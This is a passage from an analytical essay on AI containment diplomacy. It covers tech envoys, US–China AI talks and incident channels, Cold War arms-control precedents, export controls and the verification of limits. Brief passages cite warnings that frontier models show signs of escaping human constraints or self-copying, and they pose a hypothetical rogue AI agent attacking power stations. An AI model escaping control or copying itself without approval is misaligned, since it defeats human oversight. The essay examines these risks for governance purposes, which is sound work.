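1. Understand capabilities: find out which models can give this kind of help, and how soon others will.
2. Negotiate limits: agree what developers must do before they release such a model.
3. Agree on verification: decide how each government can check that the other is enforcing the limits.
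4. Pass warnings: tell the other side quickly if a dangerous model leaks or someone misuses it.

**Understanding capabilities** is the task closest to what existing envoys do. In *The rise of the tech envoy*, Bicchi studied European envoys to the San Francisco Bay Area and found three practices. Countries such as Ireland and Italy "repatriate" knowledge by getting information and contacts from their emigrants there. Other envoys export knowledge by promoting their countries' companies and regulations and connecting entrepreneurs with officials. The EU's own envoy practises "knowledge for regulation", mostly consulting people about rules the EU intends to make.

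A containment diplomat would need the first and third practices, but would rely on different information. Contacts among emigrants can tell a government which companies are growing, and perhaps what their engineers are worried about, but they can't reliably show whether an unreleased model would help someone make a pathogen. Specialists, such as those at national AI safety institutes, would have to test the model. The diplomat would get them access and understand their results well enough to negotiate on them. Denmark moved some way towards this in its 2024 strategy, when it promised to recruit an AI specialist and a quantum technology specialist for the foreign ministry.

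**Negotiating limits** is less common, and most of the examples come from cyber diplomacy. American cyber diplomats worked on international pacts against spyware, according to Defense One's *Read the State Department's new org chart* (2025), and took part in United Nations talks on how states should behave online. The spyware pacts are a useful precedent because they deal with a tool that companies sell and governments misuse. But much other tech diplomacy takes place between friendly countries. Denmark and Australia lead a network of cyber and tech ambassadors that aims to bring "like-minded" countries together, and more than 30 countries attend its annual retreat. Denmark has also signed an agreement on quantum technology with the United States, but its purpose is to promote joint work rather than to restrict anything.

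Slow negotiation is another difficulty. In *Technology diplomacy and transforming the global order*, Bjola (2025) observes that new AI models appear every month while treaties take years. He sees more hope in technical standards, which already serve some of the purposes treaties used to serve, and gives encryption as an example. A powerful enough quantum computer could break the codes that now protect most communications, and an adversary can collect encrypted messages today to read them later. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has led work on new codes that should resist such attacks, and Bjola thinks this shows that technical necessity can overcome geopolitical tension.

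Encryption standards are only partly comparable to containment. A country that adopts stronger encryption protects itself whatever its rivals do, so it has little reason to cheat, whereas a developer that accepts a limit on its models may lose business to one that doesn't. Standards would be most useful for containment where they also benefit whoever follows them, as with methods for securing a model against theft.

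**Verification** is the task for which existing posts offer the least preparation. The Danish ministry says its team works every day on AI governance, cyber security, disinformation, digital infrastructure, online platform accountability, quantum technology and human rights. It doesn't mention checking whether other states keep their promises, which is understandable because there are hardly any agreed limits to check. We can therefore learn little from tech ambassadors' experience about whether verification would work. Somebody negotiating an inspection system for data centres would learn more from arms-control officials than from tech diplomats at the consulates around San Francisco.

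**Passing warnings** is a more familiar task. Cyber diplomats helped expose Chinese hacking of critical American infrastructure, and the US State Department had a new programme for responding rapidly when hackers attacked its partners. Denmark has got companies and the authorities of friendly countries to exchange more information about cyber threats. Two former Austrian envoys, Martin Rauchbauer and Clara Blume, say their work is partly meant to build relationships that governments and companies can use in a crisis.

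These channels mainly help partners warn one another about an adversary. In a containment crisis, a government may have to warn the adversary, perhaps by admitting that one of its own companies has lost control of a dangerous technology. Publicly accusing China of hacking doesn't prepare anyone for that conversation, which requires officials who know their counterparts in Beijing and have permission to tell them bad news before the press finds out.

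### The American, British, EU and Chinese posts

The countries that matter most for an agreement have not built their posts around these tasks. The United States came closest. In 2022 the State Department created a Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, whose head reported to the deputy secretary of state. A separate special envoy's office handled AI, quantum computing and biotechnology, which are roughly the subjects a containment diplomat would cover. But its stated mission was to further America's "competitive advantages" (US State Department, *Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology*).

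In 2025 the department broke up much of this. On 11 July it dismissed nine to eleven people from the cyber bureau, including five of the eight who handled relations with particular countries and regions, Cybersecurity Dive reported. It also dismissed all five civil servants in the special envoy's office. The department moved the cyber security team to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats and left the digital policy team under the official responsible for economic growth. Painter called the changes "short-sighted and illogical" because security and digital policy overlap. The department replied that many of the offices it was closing were outdated or duplicated work done elsewhere.

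The new bureau formally opened in March 2026. On paper, it is better placed for containment than the bureau it partly replaced. Its mandate covers the misuse of AI, and its head reports to the under secretary for arms control, according to Expert Insights' *US Launches Bureau Of Emerging Threats to Address AI, Cyber, and Space* (2026). That should bring its staff closer to people who have negotiated limits on weapons. Its head, Anny Vu, had recently been America's chargé d'affaires in China, the diplomat who runs an embassy when there is no ambassador. She could be unusually well suited to passing a warning to Beijing.

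But Vu described the bureau's job as using "all tools of national power" to protect American interests, according to The Pulse of NH's *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others*. That is closer to Capri's techno-diplomacy than to Suleyman's. The bureau could still help contain dangerous technologies if American leaders decided that an agreement was in the national interest. Their willingness to negotiate one with China matters far more than how they organize their offices.

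Britain's post of technology envoy to the United States has become less visible. The first envoy, Joe White, was an entrepreneur and investor with 20 years in the digital industry, and he also served as consul general in San Francisco (*Joe White appointed HM Consul-General, San Francisco, and Technology Envoy*). The consul general's official biography, online in 2026, lists technology alongside climate and trade but doesn't include the envoy's title (*British Consul General in San Francisco*). In January 2026 the prime minister chose Varun Chandra, a business adviser, as special envoy to the United States for trade and investment (*Starmer Taps Chandra as UK Trade and Investment Envoy to US*, Bloomberg Government, 2026).

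The EU opened an office in the Bay Area in September 2022 under Gerard de Graaf, who had overseen two major EU laws on large online platforms. Buckup and Canazza (2023), in *What is tech diplomacy and why does it matter?*, report that a key part of his job was to guide companies through those laws. Unlike most envoys, he had the power of the European market behind him, since a company that ignored his seminars would still have to obey the rules if it wanted European customers. However, Bicchi argues that his appointment changed the conversation in the Bay Area by putting regulation ahead of collaboration, and took away member states' say in it. The Commission has also looked to industry for advice on AI, giving an advisory role in June 2026 to Jim Hagemann Snabe, a former head of the software company SAP (Computerworld, *Danske Jim Hagemann Snabe, der er tidligere global topchef for SAP,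 får*, 2026).

China's technology ministry had about 140 technology diplomats in embassies across more than 50 countries in 2022, according to a count cited by the Heinrich Böll Foundation. The United States had more than 150 cyber policy officers in its missions and regional bureaus at around the same time, before the cuts. China therefore had plenty of people who could, in principle, take part in talks, but its political attitude is less encouraging. Bjola and Kornprobst describe China as strict in controlling technology at home but very reluctant to accept rules agreed with other states. They also summarise research by Zhao and Meng, who found that China criticises tech diplomacy as a tool of Western dominance while developing its own closely state-directed version.

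### Objections to the idea

Some critics may worry that sending an ambassador to a company treats it as a sovereign state. Klynge invited the comparison when he called the largest American technology firms "de facto foreign policy actors" and suggested dealing with them as if they were states. Bjola similarly notes that the ten largest technology companies are together worth $18 trillion, more than China's GDP. But the two figures measure different things, since a company's market value is what investors would pay for all its expected future profits and GDP is the value of one year's production. Companies also have no courts or armies of their own.

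Treating companies as states also has a practical drawback. A company can promise only its own good behaviour, which its competitors may not follow, while a state that signs a treaty can bind everyone on its territory. Governments do need to talk to the companies that build frontier models, since those companies know most about them, but governments can do this without giving up the right to make rules. Denmark's ministry insists that setting those rules remains a political responsibility, and de Graaf has said that the EU doesn't have to justify itself for regulating the internet. The objection would be more serious if companies were given votes in a global institution than it is when diplomats only visit them.

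A stronger concern is that trade promotion will crowd out safety. Under Denmark's 2024 strategy, the same ministry is meant to press companies on their social responsibilities, help Danish firms export and attract foreign investment. An envoy who hopes a company will build a data centre in their country has a reason not to press it hard about the safety of its latest model. Trade results are also easier to show, because a minister can announce a new factory but nobody can identify a pandemic that an agreement prevented.

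It would be safer to give containment to officials who have no targets for exports or investment. Defenders of combined posts can argue that business helps envoys get meetings, and Engtoft Meldgaard agrees that an envoy has to "bring something to the table". But she adds that companies want to understand what governments are worried about. If she is right, envoys may not need trade to get a meeting. The American reorganisation did separate security from economic policy, but its critics say it also broke up a team whose members had worked well together.

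Diplomats may also lack technical depth, because they train as generalists. Bjola and Kornprobst warn that diplomats, software developers and company executives may misunderstand one another. GAO's *Cyber Diplomacy*, a report by auditors who work for the US Congress, noted that the American cyber bureau might struggle to ensure it had trained staff. A negotiator who doesn't understand how developers train a model could easily accept a limit that is simple to evade.

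No single person needs all the skills. Garcia wants diplomats to be "bilingual" in diplomacy and technology, so they can translate between engineers and policymakers. Specialists can supply the rest, and governments can require diplomats to consult them. The international health rules already require the director-general of the World Health Organization to take the advice of an expert panel before declaring an international health emergency, and an AI agreement could include the same kind of duty. The greater danger may be losing the specialists, since the State Department dismissed a whole office's civil servants in a single round of cuts.

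### Poorer states and the purpose of tech diplomacy

Many poorer states cannot afford any of this. Garcia describes countries where internet connections and even electricity are unreliable, schools lack money and skilled people emigrate. A government in that position will struggle to keep an AI specialist in its foreign ministry, let alone a team in San Francisco. Garcia recommends that governments appoint a tech envoy with a global mandate, build a small core team at headquarters with colleagues in the most important foreign posts, write a strategy that the whole government can follow, and start with a few small projects. He also favours regional policy coordination, which could let countries share some of the cost.

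Brazil has posted a tech ambassador to the Bay Area, and India's foreign ministry has created a division for new and strategic technologies. Developing countries also took part in every stage of the talks on the Global Digital Compact, a set of principles for digital cooperation that UN members adopted in September 2024. A country can therefore influence an international text without an embassy in Silicon Valley, although the compact is a declaration and so isn't binding.

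Garcia's deeper objection is that the rivalry between the United States and China dominates discussions of tech diplomacy, while most countries have other priorities. They want technology to reduce poverty, work in their own languages and reach people who don't have it. He calls for a "development-centered tech diplomacy" that spreads innovation and shares its benefits fairly. He also warns that agreements among like-minded countries are unlikely to become global if they ignore other countries' needs.

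Garcia wants technology to spread, but containment sometimes means stopping that spread, for example by limiting open-weight models. For a country that can't train its own frontier model, a free one may be the best chance of adapting AI to local needs. If the United States and China agreed to restrict such models, poorer countries would bear much of the burden without having had a say.

Countries outside the frontier could also make the agreement fail. As DNA synthesizers and capable AI models become cheaper, more countries will be able to host the dangerous work, and the weakest-link problem will get worse. A containment diplomat therefore has to offer these countries something in return for cooperating. One possibility comes from Garcia, who wants international institutions to give experts from developing countries access to supercomputers and cloud services, and to run programmes for the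 peaceful use of AI. Access to computers under international supervision would let these countries benefit from advanced models without anyone publishing the most dangerous ones. It would cost richer countries money, and it would work only if the supervised access were good enough to compete with an unrestricted model available elsewhere.

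## Agreements between two rival states

Suleyman and Bhaskar encourage states to start with agreements between two countries, most importantly the United States and China, rather than wait for every country to agree.

Two governments can reach an agreement more easily than many can, because each extra party adds relationships to manage and might refuse to sign. Two countries have one relationship between them, ten have 45, and the 193 members of the United Nations have 18,528. If each government independently has an 80% chance of accepting a given text, two will both accept it 64% of the time, while ten will all accept it only 11% of the time. Real governments influence one another, so the true figures would differ. Negotiators who need more signatures often have to weaken the text.

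A deal between the United States and China would also cover most of the relevant capability in AI, since American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable models. The argument is weaker for synthetic biology, because laboratories in dozens of countries have DNA synthesizers and the deal would not cover most of them.

Small deals are also supposed to build trust for larger ones. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, recommended starting with something easy, such as farm trade. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan 青原, 2026), an essay on global AI governance in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, makes a similar recommendation, and its suggestions include using AI for climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster rescue.

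Trust built through easy deals may not carry over to agreements on containing dangerous technologies. If China buys the soybeans it promised to buy, Americans learn much less about its reliability than if it keeps a promise it was tempted to break and could have broken in secret. Easy deals are probably most useful for helping officials get to know each other.

### From hotlines to verified limits

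Bilateral initiatives differ in how much each side has to reveal or give up. The Cold War provides an example of each main type.

| Initiative | What each side reveals | What each side gives up | US–Soviet example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Nothing, until somebody sends a message | Nothing | The direct link of 1963 |
| Incident notification | Accidents and dangerous activities | Some secrecy, and sometimes some freedom of action | The accidents agreement of 1971 and the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 |
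| Shared safety techniques | How it keeps its own systems safe | Some technical secrets | American publicity about nuclear weapon locks in the 1960s |
| Parallel pledges | Its declared policy | Whatever it promises to stop doing | The nuclear withdrawals of 1991 |
| Verified limits | Enough for the other side to check | The limited activity, and some privacy at its own sites | The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 |

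**Hotlines** are the least demanding agreements. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, and each promised to keep its own end working and deliver messages promptly to its leader. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War in June 1967, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were only going to investigate. The hotline didn't limit weapons, but it gave each leader a quick way to explain a move that the other might misread.

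An explanation helps only if the other side has some reason to believe it. Suppose an AI agent based in China attacks American power stations, and American officials think the attack is equally likely to be deliberate or an accident. They also think China would report 80% of real accidents, and would falsely report 20% of deliberate attacks as accidents. If Beijing calls to report an accident, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls from 50% to 20%. If Beijing says nothing, the chance rises to 80%. But if China were equally likely to call in both cases, American officials would learn nothing from the call. A new channel therefore needs a record of honest use, preferably from minor incidents, before a serious one happens. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes a similar point in the rest of its title, that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking".

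**Incident notification** adds a duty to warn the other side. Under the 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union had to tell each other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. They also had to announce some missile launches in advance. The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 also set rules for their navies, whose warships had been shadowing one another closely and had sometimes collided. It required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations and banned them from simulating attacks by pointing guns or missiles at its ships. Each side had to give notice of dangerous exercises, and naval officers met every year to review complaints.

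Serious incidents became less common but did not stop. In 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped American warships in the Black Sea, where the two governments disagreed about rights of passage. The agreement worked best against accidents and showing off, which neither government wanted. It couldn't settle a dispute in which one side meant to obstruct the other. An AI version would probably have the same limits. It could help if a Chinese company lost control of an agent, but not if the Chinese government had sent it on purpose.

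Rival states already have a practical need to notify each other about flaws in AI models. Qing Yuan reports that in 2026 a flaw shared by widely used open-source models harmed companies in dozens of countries, and that conflicting rules about disclosing flaws delayed the response. Two governments could fix part of this problem by agreeing on what counts as a serious flaw, who reports it and how soon.

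**Shared safety techniques** require each side to help a rival. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without the right code from arming the weapon. American officials described the general idea in public, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would copy it. The Soviet Union developed its own controls, but it is hard to know how much the American publicity contributed.

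Some AI safety research can also make models more capable, unlike a lock on a bomb, which makes the bomb safer without making it more powerful. Nicolas Miailhe, a French specialist in AI governance who co-founded AI Safety Connect, warned in an interview with the Chinese news site The Paper, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026), that developers may use research on how models work to improve performance before they use it for safety. Governments sharing safety research with a rival would do better to start with techniques that add little to the rival's capabilities, such as methods for stopping thieves from copying a model.

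**Parallel pledges** are promises that two states make side by side, usually with no way to check that they are kept. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from bases around the world. Mikhail Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar promises. The two sides took thousands of weapons out of service much faster than they could have negotiated a treaty. But they had arranged no inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia hadn't kept all its promises. Under an earlier pair of pledges, the two powers stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, but the Soviet Union started again in September 1961.

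**Verified limits** are the only type of agreement that both restrains a rival and shows that it is complying. The 1972 missile agreements relied mainly on satellites for verification, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its missiles from them. The INF Treaty banned all the two states' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each gave the other detailed lists of its missiles and sites, allowed inspectors in at short notice, and accepted a permanent watch at the gates of one missile factory. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

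The Cold War gives only weak support to the idea that one type of deal leads naturally to the next. American and Soviet diplomats agreed to the hotline in 1963 and a partial ban on nuclear tests a few weeks later, but the hotline did not obviously cause the ban. Both followed from the fright that the Cuban crisis gave their leaders. The two sides took another 24 years to accept the INF Treaty's intrusive inspections, and did so only after Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy. Small deals made the later ones easier to run, because officials had procedures and colleagues to work with, but didn't create the political will for them. AI is also changing so fast that governments are unlikely to have 24 years to reach a comparable agreement.

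### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments began official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. President Biden and President Xi Jinping had agreed to the talks at a summit in California the previous November. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, while Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on China's technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting.

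The first substantive result came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This parallel pledge required little of either government, since neither had announced any wish to hand that decision to a machine. It also left open how much a computer could influence the decision. An officer who has four minutes to act on a computer's warning is still in control, but the computer may have largely determined what the officer decides.

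The talks resumed under President Trump, when the two countries agreed to a new round on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials say the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. If so, China can presumably learn the same things about the United States. Each side will be less open if it suspects that the other has come mainly to gather intelligence.

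In September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would next meet by November, and a communication channel for incidents. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments had agreed to set up a hotline, as the Cold War rivals had, but had not published duties like those in the 1971 agreement.

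The two governments had not quite agreed on the dialogue's name either. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general, so the dialogue covers much more than superintelligence in the usual sense. The White House said both sides would use the term, but the Chinese government's text calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both texts. The difference is small, but negotiators will need to agree on much harder terms to define a reportable incident.

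In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a start on sharing safety techniques. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

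Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The account from China's state news agency is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the report doesn't mention military decisions.

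If Bessent's version is accurate, this pledge is much broader than the Lima pledge. A nuclear launch is a single, rare decision, whereas armed forces make thousands of decisions a day about what to watch, jam or shoot down. A human could be "involved" by approving each strike, or only by writing the rules that a machine follows. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how the understanding would work by the end of November.

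Trump's own position is unclear. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). A day later he said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). These statements are compatible if he means a few narrow arrangements with China and little regulation at home. A serious joint limit on what companies may develop would conflict with them, because each government would have to enforce it through domestic rules.

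The clearest change on the Chinese side is in how an official publication describes the danger. In the essay dated 16 November, Qing Yuan warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. In 2023 Bremmer and Suleyman thought both governments feared each other's lead more than the technology. The essay is some evidence that the Chinese government's view is changing.

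The journal piece shouldn't be taken as a change of policy. The LessWrong post notes that some readers may see the piece as only the journal's view, and that it doesn't call for slowing down. The post also describes Chinese companies that are openly interested in AI that improves itself. The developer Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". If the Chinese government fears losing control of AI but encourages its companies to automate AI research, it is in much the same position as the American government.

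By early December 2026, the two countries had a communication channel, a dialogue that may lead to shared testing methods, and two pledges about human control. They had not published a definition of an incident or made any agreement that either could verify. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami later in December.

### Unofficial talks

Experts often discuss these subjects before governments do. In a track-two dialogue, people from different countries meet unofficially, without authority to commit their governments. The best-known Cold War example is Pugwash, a series of conferences that began in 1957 and brought together Western and Soviet scientists. Participants discussed ways to monitor a nuclear test ban and helped persuade Soviet officials that missile defences could make the arms race worse. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed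 to limit such defences in 1972. The scientists' influence is difficult to separate from that of other advisers, but they gave the diplomats ideas that both sides had already examined.

Several similar groups discuss AI. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and participants have worked on a shared glossary of terms. The glossary is useful preparation because the two governments still use different names for their own dialogue. Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, includes the scientists who met in Venice. At an earlier meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines for AI systems. For example, no system should help people design weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without human approval. Experts met at Brookings again in October 2026 to discuss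 how the official dialogue could work, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

Unofficial talks allow scientists to admit that nobody knows how to control a certain kind of system, which officials might avoid for fear of exposing a national weakness. But the participants tend to be people who already want cooperation, so their agreement is weak evidence that their governments will agree. Chinese experts may also be less free than their American colleagues to depart from official policy. These groups could usefully draft the details that the September announcement left out, starting with a list of reportable incidents.

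### Deals for advantage and export controls

Governments also make technology deals unrelated to containment. One example is Pax Silica, a coalition the US State Department launched in December 2025. Its members cooperate on the minerals, chips, energy and computing facilities that AI companies need, and aim to depend less on suppliers who might use their position to apply pressure. Japan and South Korea were among the first to join, and China is not a member. The United States has enlarged the coalition through bilateral arrangements, including with Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India in early 2026.

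Two questions help distinguish a deal like Pax Silica from a containment deal: whether the signatories restrict any dangerous activity of their own, and whether their rival would be safer if the deal worked. A channel that warns of runaway AI agents would make the rival safer, even though it restricts little. Pax Silica appears to do neither. Its members want to build more AI while depending less on China, and its success would make Beijing more worried about falling behind.

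A deal made for advantage can later help with containment. A group of countries that controls the supply of advanced chips could deter cheating on an AI treaty by threatening to cut off any government that broke it. But the group would also have to promise to keep supplying governments that obeyed the treaty. Without that promise, China would face the penalty whether or not it cheated, so the penalty would give it no reason to cooperate.

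The same reasoning applies to export controls. Restricting sales of advanced chips makes large training runs abroad slower and more expensive, so fewer foreign developers reach the frontier, and those that do get there later. This delay usually shrinks over time as companies smuggle chips, rent computers in other countries, find more efficient methods or learn to make their own chips.

Export controls can also damage trust. Qing Yuan says repeated rounds of unilateral controls have reduced trust between major powers, making it harder to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment. China has an interest in making this argument because it wants the chips. But the complaint is plausible, since American officials have often justified controls as a way to stay ahead. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expected several disputes, including one over new American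 curbs on AI chips, to test the new goodwill after Shenzhen.

Controls could also weaken the United States' position in later negotiations. Miailhe argues that the two countries' dependence on each other gives them a practical basis for common rules, because American chips matter in China and Chinese models are popular around the world. If controls push China to build a complete chip industry of its own, the United States will have less to offer and less to threaten with.

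On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry published its own draft controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft would require permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports.

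The draft would therefore do little to contain open-weight models, though it would do more to keep valuable know-how in China. It may matter for diplomacy mainly because each side now has controls it could relax in exchange for the other relaxing its own.

The two states could also coordinate their controls on third countries. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with nuclear technology in the mid-1970s, when both helped to found the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India tested a nuclear device. They were still rivals, but neither wanted more countries to get the bomb. In an AI equivalent, Washington and Beijing might agree to stop their companies from publishing models that can guide someone through making a pathogen. Such a rule would restrict companies in both countries, while unilateral chip controls mostly restrict the other side's.

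### Whether talks can survive other disputes

The most immediate danger is that the two governments will use AI talks as leverage in other disputes. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the September discussions on AI took place during economic and trade consultations. Bessent is responsible for both subjects, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, either government could suspend the AI dialogue to show displeasure.

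After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended talks with the United States on climate change and cancelled several military talks. In July 2024 it suspended talks on arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Crisis channels can also fail. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined the US defence secretary's request to talk.

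Some Chinese analysts object to such channels on principle. They argue that crisis arrangements make it safer for American forces to operate near China and so encourage them to do it more often, as a seat belt might encourage someone to drive fast. The same could happen with AI if a company or government took bigger risks because it knew it could warn the other side. The effect seems unlikely to be large, because a warning can't undo the release of a dangerous model.

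Linking AI to trade also helps get the attention of leaders, who might otherwise leave the subject to officials without the power to agree to anything. The Geneva talks of 2024 were separate from trade bargaining and led to no regular series of meetings. As a reasonable compromise, leaders could create the arrangements at summits and then hand them to specialists who keep working when relations are bad. The best model is the Incidents at Sea agreement, which naval officers ran with little publicity. They kept up their reviews during the hostility of the 1980s with only minor interruptions.

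*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States kept chip export controls out of its September proposal. This makes sense for an alert channel, which both sides need whatever they think about chips. Leaving export controls out is less likely to work for a limit on frontier training, because China will not want to accept a limit while the United States also restricts the chips it could use within that limit.

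### Checking the other side

A second difficulty is that neither government can easily check what the other is doing. Inspectors can count missiles and watch a factory gate, but an AI model is a file that someone can copy in secret. The pledges on human control are even harder to verify. An inspector who saw an officer at the controls in a command centre wouldn't know whether the officer considers the computer's recommendations or approves them all without thinking.

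Secret cheating is a real risk. The Soviet Union joined the international ban on biological weapons in the 1970s and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspections, and Western governments learned the programme's full scale only when scientists defected around the end of the Cold War. This discouraging precedent is the most relevant one for synthetic biology.

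But verification doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a government gains 1 by cheating if it gets away with it, and loses 3 if its rival catches it and retaliates. If d is the chance of being caught, the expected gain from cheating is:

(1 − d) × 1 − d × 3 = 1 − 4d

This is negative when d is above 25%, so even fairly unreliable checks could deter cheating. But if secret cheating would win a decisive advantage worth 30, the chance of being caught would have to exceed about 91%. Imperfect checks may therefore be good enough for limits on helping terrorists, where a government gains little by cheating, but they are much less adequate for a ban on building superintelligence.

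Several useful deals need little or no verification. A government that receives a false alarm over a hotline can investigate it before acting. If China shares a method for securing models, American engineers can test it themselves. Each side also has intelligence agencies, satellites that can see large data centres, and some chance of hearing from whistleblowers. These wouldn't reveal what a data centre was computing. Finding that out would probably require inspections or monitoring equipment on the chips. The two governments could try these methods at one site in each country before either accepted a limit that depended on them.

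### What happens to everyone else

Deals between two powers also exclude most of the people they affect. An essay by Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures showing that a few rich countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of AI venture capital. The essay condemns governments that bypass the United Nations to form small clubs. Its target is American coalitions, but the criticism would also apply to a private deal between Washington and Beijing, which would include even fewer countries.

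The effect on other countries depends on the deal. They lose nothing when two powers warn each other about a runaway AI agent, and they may benefit if the powers pass the warning on. Limits on open-weight models would hurt them much more. Miailhe says representatives of poorer countries have already told him they fear AI will create a new kind of technological dependence.

A two-power deal can also become the basis for a wider one. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of what became the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Without their agreement, there would probably have been no treaty. Other governments then forced changes, so the final text recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. Nearly every state eventually joined, although many still complain that the nuclear powers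 have not kept their promises.

Miailhe recommends a similar order for AI. He wants the United States and China to set shared minimum standards on loss of control and criminal misuse, start with detecting and responding to incidents, and gradually bring in more countries. The presidents have already widened their nuclear discussions slightly. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held their first three-way talks in Shenzhen in November. The Associated Press, in *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026), described the meeting as either a possible turning point or a soon-forgotten photo opportunity.

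Adding Russia wouldn't satisfy countries that want cheap access to AI and a say in the rules. The two powers could share incident alerts with other governments from the start, which would take little effort and give those governments a reason to report their own incidents. They could also consult the countries that depend on open models before restricting those models. Both steps would slow the negotiations somewhat, but companies would find it harder to escape the agreement by moving abroad if other countries had helped write it.

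## What a lender of last resort for technology would mean

Even a well-drafted agreement will not prevent every accident or theft, so somebody has to act when prevention fails. The wider programme of techno-diplomacy gives this job to a "lender of last resort" for technology. The phrase comes from banking, where Francis Baring coined it in 1797.

### How the financial original works

Banks let depositors withdraw their money at any time, but lend most of it out for years. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100. It has 20 in cash, and borrowers will eventually repay it 90, so it can pay everyone if it has time. But if it has to sell the loans quickly, it will get only 40 for them. If every depositor asks for their money today, the bank can raise only 60, and 40 goes unpaid.

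The bank pays people in the order they arrive, so each depositor has a reason to run first. To raise 1 in a hurry, the bank has to give up loans worth 2.25, and even a partial run, with withdrawals of more than 28, leaves it unable to repay the remaining depositors in full. Someone who knows the bank was sound yesterday should still run if they expect others to withdraw 30. Paul Tucker, in *The lender of last resort and modern central banking*, contrasts this with house insurance. A householder who loses confidence in the insurer cannot claim until the house has burnt down, whereas a worried depositor can withdraw at once.

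A lender with enough money removes the reason to run. It lends the bank 80 against the bank's loans, and the bank pays every depositor. Later the bank collects the 90 and repays the lender with interest. If depositors know in advance that the lender will do this, they may not run, in which case the lender doesn't have to lend anything.

Walter Bagehot, a Victorian journalist, set out the rules for such lending after London's banking panic of 1866. In Tucker's paraphrase, central banks should make clear that they will lend early and freely, to sound firms, against good collateral, and at a higher rate than in normal times. If the lender hesitates or sets a low limit, depositors still have a reason to run. Collateral is property that the lender can keep if the borrower doesn't repay, so it protects public money. The high rate encourages banks to borrow elsewhere when they can.

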